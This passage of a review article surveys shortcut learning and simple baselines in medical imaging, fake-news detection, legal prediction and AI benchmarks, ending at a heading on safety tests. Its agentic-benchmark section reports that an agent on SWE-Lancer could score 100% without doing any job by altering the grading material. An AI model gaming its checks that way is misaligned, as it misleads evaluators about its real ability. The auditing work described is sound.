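where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct label. The shortcut's weight therefore grows three times as fast. Since its input is also three times as large, it contributes nine times as much to the prediction, or 90% of the total. As p approaches 1, the factor (1 − p) approaches zero and learning nearly stops, with the intended cue barely used. If the two cues later disagree, the model follows the shortcut.

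Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar tendency in deep networks. They compare it to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, which explains why speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". With the usual loss function, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and gradient descent favours simple functions. What counts as simple depends on the network's design. In their example, a network trained to tell stars from moons sorted the pictures by the object's position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used that shortcut.

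In X-rays, the scanner is an easy cue because it affects the whole picture, while a fracture may change only a small part. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each hip X-ray into a list of numbers. The model of scanner used explained 59% of the variation along the direction in which these lists differed most.

Ease of extraction only partly explains why models learn shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work in which models relied on a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the intended cue. Noise in the intended cue can also make a shortcut more predictive. For example, if the background of a photograph identifies a water bird 95% of the time, but the bird is so blurred that its shape identifies it only 90% of the time, the background is the better predictor in those data.

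According to the same survey, very large models can also avoid relying on the intended cue by memorising the examples that a shortcut gets wrong. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs show water birds on water and land birds on land. A large model can bring its training loss close to zero by using the background for those 950 and memorising the other 50, without learning much about birds.

### Hospital differences in pneumonia X-rays

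A logistic regression on named clinical variables, such as age, temperature and white blood cell count, doesn't use marks at the edge of an X-ray. If a network that uses the X-rays beats it, the size of the gap does not show whether the advantage comes from the lungs or from those marks. A more informative baseline predicts the label using only the hospital's identity.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in the Indiana network. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH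 patient reached 0.861.

For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC follows from two percentages:

AUC = (1 + s₁ − s₀) / 2

Here s₁ is the share of positive cases that have the cue, and s₀ is the share of negative cases that have it. In the test set, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai, so the formula gives (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86.

Scoring each hospital separately removes this advantage. The same network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of networks trained at only one hospital. Training on both hospitals therefore made the network no better at ranking patients within either, and its higher score on the combined test set came mostly from telling the hospitals apart.

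The network had also learned something about pneumonia, since its AUC was 0.815 on data from Indiana, which supplied no training images. The single-hospital networks scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rank the three networks reliably.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the rates at the two hospitals varied between sets. The second column below gives the result of the formula above for those rates, and the other two give the networks' AUCs.

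| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on new patients from the same hospitals, but it did no better on patients from Indiana. Only the rates differed between the five sets, so this result is stronger evidence than the first experiment alone that the network used the hospital as a cue.

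A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but removing them would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Shortcuts can remain even when all the data comes from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency patients from ward patients in every test image. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the scanners' images only when they looked through the X-rays by hand.

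A baseline also has to include the right variables. When Badgeley and colleagues compared hip-fracture patients with others of similar age and sex, their network's AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched patients on weight and symptoms, and to chance only when they matched on scanner, department and other details of hospital handling. A baseline with only age and sex would have missed most of the confounding.

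Another check is to keep the images but replace the label with one that they should not reveal. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. These scores may partly reflect age or sex, which can affect both knees and diet. But no doctor could tell from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoids beer, so the AUC of 0.73 is a reason to be cautious about a similar score for a disease.

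### Image source in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020 several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar dataset, in which all 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites and all 112,120 negative images came from NIH. A rule that used only an image's collection would therefore have an AUC of 1.

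The network received only pixels, but the collections differed visibly. Journals had added arrows to some images, the letters marking left and right differed in style, and patients' shoulders were at different heights. When the researchers tested the network on images from Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance.

They also edited the images to see which details mattered. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left-right markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

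Collecting all the images in one region did not prevent the problem. A second dataset used only images from around Valencia, Spain, but its negative images came from one hospital and its positive images from several, taken at different times. Networks trained on it also did well on new images from the same source and poorly on images from other sources. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern.

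DeGrave and colleagues tried two simpler models, a smaller network and a logistic regression, and both lost as much performance on new data as the large network. The logistic regression was not a transparent baseline, because its inputs were 1,024 features computed by another network, which nobody can interpret directly. Those features could carry the same clues about the source.

Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. The networks could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, even at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network that uses it as a shortcut will pass the test.

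When a dataset does not record the source of each image, researchers can test for particular cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it, the property is a possible shortcut. Among four real COVID-19 datasets, only COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, showed shortcuts in sharpness and contrast. The other three may still contain shortcuts that the models were not designed to detect.

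Hiding parts of the image is a more general test. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts from models trained on masked chest X-rays, but no sign of one in the scores on eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. A shortcut could still exist in the eye photographs, because masking can miss one that lies in the same area as the disease.

### A fake-news corpus that word counts can solve

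In text, a readable model can often use the same shortcut as a black box, because both receive the words. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited ISOT, a widely used collection also known as "Fake and Real News". It contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Published models often score above 0.98 on it, although checking a news story usually requires evidence from outside the text.

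The audit used linear models that give a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To check the procedure, Verma first shuffled the labels. The AUC was 0.497, about chance, so the code was not creating a signal.

The first baseline used only the subject field, a topic label attached to each article, and had an F1 score of 1.000. Real articles always had the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while fake ones had one of six other subjects. Any model that receives this field can classify every article correctly without using the article's text, much as hypothesis-only baselines can answer some questions about sentence pairs using only one of the sentences.

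Logistic regression on the text, without the subject field, scored 0.9935, but two leaks remained. In the usual random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. The tag "(Reuters)" appeared in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a rule that calls articles with the tag real and the rest fake would be right 99.6% of the time.

Removing these leaks made little difference. F1 fell to 0.9865 without duplicates, 0.9886 without the agency's name, and 0.9814 without either. Duplicates can add little when a model already classifies nearly every new article correctly, and the model had many other clues to use in place of the agency's name.

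Verma looked for those clues by reading the weights. Words typical of agency reports, such as "said", "factbox" and the names of weekdays, counted as evidence that an article was real. "Video", "featured image" and "getty images" counted as evidence that it was fake. These words reflect how each publisher writes and formats its pages, and have little to do with whether a story is true.

The difference in style was spread over so many words that a word filter could not remove it. After Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights, F1 was still 0.926. Training on only 543 articles gave 0.933, and headlines alone gave 0.927. Reading the weights revealed the kind of cue the model used, but not a short list of words to delete.

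### What happened when the topic or the source changed

To weaken the link between style and label, Verma trained the models on some subjects and tested them on others. The training set contained real articles about politics and fake articles from three subjects, and the test set contained real articles about world news and fake articles from the other three. Fake articles made up 11.9% of this test set, compared with 46.1% in the random split.

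The table reports average precision, which is computed from a ranking of articles from most to least suspicious. For each fake article, precision is the share of fakes among that article and those ranked above it, and the score is the average of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of fakes in the test set. The passive-aggressive model is a linear model that changes its weights only when an article is misclassified or too close to the boundary. DistilBERT is a neural language model with about 66 million parameters. The last column shows results on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 short political statements rated by fact-checkers.

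| Model | F1, random split | Average precision, random split | Average precision, new subjects | AUC on LIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.9814 | 0.9985 | 0.9018 | 0.540 |
| Passive-aggressive | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.562 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 0.569 |

On the random split, DistilBERT beat the better linear model by less than one point, so a check for a large gap between simple and powerful models would not have flagged anything. The warning sign was the linear models' high scores. Word counts contain little of the information needed to check whether a story is true, so a model that uses them to classify 98% of articles correctly is probably detecting something else. When a simple model and a powerful one both score near the maximum on a task that should be hard, the small gap between them is a reason to suspect a shortcut.

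DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision on new subjects, compared with 5.2 for the passive-aggressive model. Some of the loss occurs because each ranking mistake lowers average precision more when fake articles are rare. This effect cannot be the main reason, because a split by date had a similar share of fakes (11.3%) and the passive-aggressive model still scored 0.9964. Later articles from the same publishers have the same style, so the date split did not expose the shortcut.

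Limited evidence suggests that a more powerful model relies more on the shortcut. Verma trained DistilBERT with five random seeds, and every run did worse on new subjects than the passive-aggressive model. But logistic regression lost 9.7 points, and DistilBERT's best seed scored 0.923, above logistic regression's 0.902. The study tested only one neural model and did not tune its settings. In the COVID-19 study, simpler models failed as badly as the large one. Greater capacity can therefore increase a model's reliance on a shortcut, but using a simpler model does not reliably prevent it.

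DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects, so validation did not reveal that it would fail on new subjects. On those, it labelled nearly everything as fake, and its F1 fell to 0.259. A better cut-off would have raised this to 0.802, but choosing one requires labelled articles from the new subjects.

On LIAR, all three models were close to guessing, and none was more accurate than always answering "real". LIAR differs from ISOT in length as well as source, since its statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles average 415. Full articles from other publishers would be a cleaner test. Still, the models' near-perfect scores on ISOT did not reflect a general ability to recognise false claims.

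Verma argues that scores on ISOT alone cannot distinguish a model that checks the facts from one that recognises the publisher. ISOT has no false articles from Reuters and no true ones from the flagged websites, so both models would give the same answer on every article. Training tends to produce whichever rule is easier to learn, which here is recognising the publisher's style. Verma does not rule out that some model or training method could learn to judge truth from ISOT.

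### Court outcomes in text written after the decision

While the fake-news labels were tied to the publisher, the usual problem in research on predicting court decisions is that the text describing a case often comes from the judgment itself, which is written after the case is decided. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted whether the worker would win, lose or get some other result, such as a postponement. A language model had written the summaries from published judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome.

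The best model was linear and used 5,000 three-word phrases. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, was 62.3 out of 100. Legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 51. A simple model that beats specialists on the same information could have found a pattern they missed, or could be using clues to the outcome left in the text.

The researchers asked the experts to mark test claims whose text revealed the result. At least one of two experts marked 289 of the 1,128 claims. Nearly all the trained models did better on the marked claims than on the unmarked ones. The exception, a linear model that used only single words, scored 0.01 lower on the marked claims. Its lower score suggests that the marked claims were not simply easier. Watson and colleagues think this model missed the clues because the clues are usually phrases, such as "judgment for claimant".

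Comparing two readable models can help locate a shortcut. If a model that uses phrases gains on the suspect cases and a model that uses single words does not, the shortcut probably depends on word combinations.

The researchers also looked at the phrase model's weights. They asked a language model, DeepSeek, to pick out phrases that might reveal the outcome, without showing it the weights. It picked 200 of the 5,000 phrases, and these were more likely than the others to have very large weights. "Claimant failed to", for example, was strong evidence of a loss.

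This list is not very reliable. On a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with DeepSeek only 53% of the time on whether a phrase was a leak, and a doctoral student agreed 67% of the time. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", predicted a win, but it may simply describe a common complaint about unpaid wages, which a worker could make before any hearing.

Three experiments measured how much the 200 phrases mattered.

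| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 | 61.62 |

A model given only the 200 phrases beat the legal experts, a clear warning of possible leakage. But removing those phrases before training lowered the score by only 0.65 points, and Watson and colleagues conclude that the remaining text contains genuine legal signal. That signal could also be a shortcut, as it was in the fake-news audit, where removing the obvious leaks also made little difference. A judge who has already decided a case may choose and describe the facts in a way that supports the decision, and removing a list of phrases would not remove that influence.

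Documents written before the decision would provide a better test. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when models used such documents instead of judgment summaries. Early documents may lack facts that emerge later, which could explain part of that fall. For the UK tribunal, the equivalent documents would be the claim form and the employer's response, which researchers can rarely obtain.

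## What do simple baselines find in tests of AI capability?

Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A reading benchmark, for example, should reward a model only for understanding the text. Researchers look for level alarms by running baselines without the question, the image or even the ability to act.

### Sentence pairs with one sentence missing

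Much of this work builds on studies of SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier. To build it, researchers showed online workers a photo caption, called the premise, and had them write three sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. A model has to label each hypothesis as one of these three kinds. Without the caption it should have to guess, and always choosing the most common label is right 34.3% of the time.

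Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly without the captions. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. A logistic regression gave similar results.

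The cues came from the workers' habits. Many wrote a false sentence by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no", or by having someone sleep, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a possibly true one, they often invented a purpose or detail, so these sentences tended to be longer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were possibly true ones. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because "There are animals outdoors" was their example for two dogs running through a field.

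*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested ten sentence-pair datasets with a neural network that was given only the hypothesis from each pair. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that read both sentences scored 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it learned nothing beyond the most common label.

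Models that read both sentences may also rely on the cues, but this is harder to establish. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their classifier got each example right, then scored three leading models on each part. The best model was right on 86.5% of the whole set, 93.4% of the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% of those it got wrong. Reliance on give-away words would explain this gap, but the examples the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

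Deleting the first part would not have produced a clean test. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", for example, the word then signals that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. The cues therefore remain in SNLI, and researchers can identify some of them with a readable model. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a logistic regression on single words and negations predicted with more than 78% accuracy which hypotheses would make a hypothesis-only model confident.

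Having a language model write the hypotheses does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a word-based classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses. It correctly classified 64% of SNLI's own evaluation set and 82% of a set written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same cues as the human-written ones, but stronger.

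A low hypothesis-only score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is informative, either. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on its examples, which people wrote to fool existing models. But in the second and third rounds of writing, a model that read both sentences did little better than a hypothesis-only one, because the examples were too hard for it.

### Answer options without the question

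Multiple-choice tests of language models allow a similar check, in which the model sees the answer options but not the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open language models this way on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a short passage). The models saw between 5 and 25 solved examples but had no further training. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 had the largest advantage, on HellaSwag, where it was right 58.5% of the time, 33 percentage points more than that rule.

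Because language models are not transparent, the researchers had to run experiments to explain these scores. To test whether the models had memorised the questions, they showed each question with all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models scored about the same as they would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. The models might also have favoured certain options on their own, such as those that contain "always". In several cases, however, they did better when they saw all the options together than when they judged each one alone, so they were probably comparing the options.

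A less worrying explanation is that the four options can reveal what the question was about. When the researchers told the models to guess the missing question and then answer their own guess, the models did about as well as when they chose directly from the options. In 43 cases on ARC, LLaMA-2 guessed a question that had an answer among the options and led to the correct choice. In 42% of these, the guess had the same meaning as the original question. A language model that sees only the options can therefore beat chance partly through reasoning and general knowledge. A word-count classifier cannot reconstruct a question, so its score is easier to interpret.

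Prompting a model can also understate how much the options reveal about the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose from the options alone and tested it on held-out questions. On MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 23% without this training.

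The table gives results for six benchmarks. Because guessing works better with fewer options, the last column rescales the accuracy so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
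| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

Machine-written options seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to add wrong options to MMLU questions, which made guessing less effective but made the correct option easier to recognise. HellaSwag combines human-written correct answers with machine-written wrong ones.

Other researchers selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to reduce such problems. Without the question, prompted models do score lower on GoldenSwag than on the full benchmark, but the trained model scored higher, so the cleaning removed only some of the cues. The figure for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, may be too high because it pools two versions of the benchmark, and a random split could put one version of a question in the training set and the other in the test set.

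Some of the cues are simple enough to state as fixed rules. In one MMLU-Pro question about the entropy of a gas, nine options had the unit J/K and the correct one was just "0". In another, the correct option was much longer than the rest. "Choose the odd one out" and "choose the longest" are transparent baselines, and the first has worked on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

None of this proves that models exploit the options when they can also see the question. Withholding the options is one way to avoid this doubt. In answer matching, the model answers in its own words, and a second model checks its answer against the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared this with multiple choice on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose answers software can check reliably. They measured how well each method agreed with the software, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is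 perfect. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a small model as the checker, and multiple choice scored 0.26.

In most of the disagreements, the model got credit on the multiple-choice version of a problem that it did not solve without options. Some of that credit may reflect a real skill, such as testing each option in turn, but that is easier than finding the answer. Answer matching does not suit every question. Chandak and colleagues graded 800 MMLU-Pro questions by hand and kept only 493, because the others were too vague without options or had more than one correct answer.

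### Word counts on 19 benchmarks

A baseline can also receive the whole question but be too simple to understand it. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regressions on 19 benchmarks of legal, moral, causal, spatial and other reasoning. The features were counts of words and word pairs, or general measures such as readability. Within each benchmark, every question had the same possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", so a classifier could learn which words tended to go with which answer. The team chose the features on a validation set and reported results on a separate test set.

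They measured success with Cohen's κ (kappa), which adjusts accuracy for chance in the same way as the table above. With two equally common answers, a κ of 0.2 corresponds to an accuracy of 60%, and a κ of 0.6 to 80%. The best classifier exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two of those nine, SpaceNLI and Corporate Lobbying.

How worrying these scores are depends on the task. SpaceNLI tests whether one statement about locations follows from another, which should depend on how the words are combined. Corporate Lobbying tests whether a bill is relevant to a company, and the words in the bill may be fair evidence of that.

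The team also looked for signs that language models use these cues by comparing the accuracy of 44 models on questions the logistic regression got right and on those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the first group, with moderate statistical support. The evidence for the other seven developers was weak or absent, but many of them had only two models in the study, so the team could have missed a real effect.

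Pacchiardi and colleagues do not consider the result conclusive, because questions that can be answered from word counts may also be easier in general. An experiment that changes the suspected words without changing the correct answer would provide stronger evidence.

### Hiding the image and training on the test

For benchmarks with images or video, researchers often run a blind test, in which the model receives only the text. A high blind score has two possible explanations, and the test alone cannot distinguish them. The model may be using general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or the benchmark's answers may follow a pattern that a model could learn, such as "the answer to a counting question is usually 2".

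Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to do so, called the Test-set Stress-Test. The team, from New York University, intends it for designers to use before they release a benchmark. It has five steps:

1. Remove the images or video and keep the questions and answer options.
2. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
3. Train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and correct answers in four of the parts.
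4. Score the model on the fifth part, then repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Subtract the score of the same language model without this training.

The result is the average gain per question:

Δ = (1/N) Σₓ [s(x) − s₀(x)]

Here N is the number of questions, s(x) is the trained model's score on question x, and s₀(x) is the untrained model's score. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, the score is higher the closer the answer is to the correct one.

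Qwen2-7B's prior knowledge contributes to both scores, so the subtraction in the last step largely cancels it out. The difference mainly reflects patterns the model learned from the other test questions.

The table shows the results out of 100. The column for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it is not directly comparable with the other columns.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
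|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The largest gains were on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding from videos of rooms, and CV-Bench, which tests basic visual skills. Their designers generated the questions from templates, which makes patterns more likely. CV-Bench's gain is uncertain because it ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs.

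MMMU, a benchmark that requires specialist knowledge, had almost no gain, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Many MMMU questions therefore do not need the image, mostly because a model can answer them from what it already knows. In support of this explanation, blind scores in one family of models rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. The gain on MMMU depends on the scoring rule. Measured by accuracy, it was 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar, whose designers had filtered out questions that language models could answer without the image.

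The extra training revealed a difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench that an ordinary blind test would have missed. Before the extra training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on both, with 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

Prior knowledge includes any test questions that a model memorised during its original training, and hiding part of the input is a poor way to detect them. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) trained models on 300 test questions and held back another 300. They showed each model only the last seven words of every question, along with the options, and treated a correct answer as a sign of memorisation. This method's F1 score ranged from 51 to 71 out of 100 across models and benchmarks, while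 flagging all 600 questions as memorised would have scored 67. Checking whether the model could reproduce the wording of the answer options scored much higher, at 82 to 100.

### Can ordinary training exploit the same patterns?

The stress test gives the baseline the correct answers to most of the test, which a model under evaluation should not have, so the baseline's gain does not estimate how much any published score is inflated. However, a model can learn the same patterns from training data that resembles the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions they generated from other rooms using VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without, so the model improved nearly as much when it could not see the rooms.

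To identify the patterns, the team also built a version of the test with a random forest. Its features come from the text and the answers to the training questions, such as the type of object and the average answer for that type. The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. It scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0 for a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer to each type of question. On CV-Bench it scored 56.1, compared with 41.8 for guessing.

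A forest of hundreds of trees is not transparent, but on questions about object size it behaved much like a simple rule, which is to answer with the typical size for that kind of object. The average size of that kind of object (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 0.968 of the forest's total feature importance of 1. The rule works well for dishwashers, which averaged 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and poorly for ceiling lights, which averaged 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm. The forest scored 61.4 on these questions, compared with 29.9 for the frequency baseline. Designers could weaken the pattern by dropping objects whose size hardly varies or by including more unusual examples.

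Simple counts show other patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and a bookcase was correct in none of the 42 that included one.

The baseline itself can suffer from leakage. Some of the forest's features are averages of correct answers, which can leak in the same way as target encoding. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the held-out answers and confirming that no feature changes. A random split can also place questions about the same room in both the training and held-out sets. With a grouped split, which keeps those questions together, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0.

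### Removing the predictable questions

The team then wrote filters by hand to remove questions that were easy to predict from answer statistics, such as those about objects close to the average size for their type. The filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B after training on the 10,000 similar questions.

| Test set | With video | Without video | Difference |
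|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased VSI-Bench | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The blind score fell by 12.7 points and the score with video by 8.4. The model had probably been using the patterns even when it could see the video, although the remaining questions may also be harder. Removing the same number of questions at random left an average gap of 12.4 points between the two scores, so the gap widened because of which questions were removed, not because the test was smaller.

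The debiased set still contains patterns. After training on similar questions, the same model's blind score on this set rose from 20.3 to 32.0. The difference between scores with and without video also grew substantially for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest original blind scores. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the two sets are not interchangeable.

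The language model and the forest gave broadly similar results for which benchmarks contain patterns, but not for which questions to remove. In one comparison on VSI-Bench, the language model selected 200 questions and the forest selected 1,000. Only 68 questions were in both sets, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The stress test is therefore better evidence about a whole benchmark than about any single question.

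### Agents that do nothing

Some benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, such as changing a booking in a database. The score usually depends on the final result. The simplest baseline is an agent that takes no action, and it should fail nearly every task.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, evaluated such an agent on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

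The do-nothing agent passed because some tasks are impossible by design. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that does not allow changes. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses. The benchmark counts the task as a success if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful despite this score. Its 35% could have come entirely from the impossible tasks, in which case it solved none of the others, or entirely from the other 62% of tasks, in which case it solved 35/62, or 56%, of them. Reporting the two groups separately would show which is closer to the truth, and a test that also checked whether the agent had looked up the ticket could distinguish a correct refusal from inaction.

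Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch faults like this one. Its first part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, meaning that the scoring correctly identifies success, and the third covers reporting. The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten.

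Some of the faults were larger than the one in τ-bench. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job by altering the material used for grading. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, incomplete checks overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Do-nothing agents can reveal tasks that are too easy to pass, but not tasks that are impossible by accident. In OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, changes to websites after its release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section. This lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points. A do-nothing agent would not have exposed the fault, because it fails both broken and working tasks. The checklist therefore also recommends a reference program that can solve every task.

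Surprisingly consistent success can be a warning too. While applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the researchers noticed that agents passed one type of test in every trial run. They found a fault in the test environment, and success rates fell by 10% after they fixed it.

Trivial agents cost almost nothing to run, but benchmark developers seldom report how these agents score. Zhu and colleagues gave credit for such reporting to only one of the ten benchmarks, the general-assistant test GAIA, whose developers had reported results for a search engine. As an example of good reporting, Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, and it scored 0%.

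## What do simple baselines find in tests of AI safety?

Safety tests check, for example, whether a model tells the truth or lacks dangerous knowledge. Many use multiple-choice questions or pairs of true and false answers, so they can contain the same kinds of cues as capability benchmarks.

### Two versions of TruthfulQA

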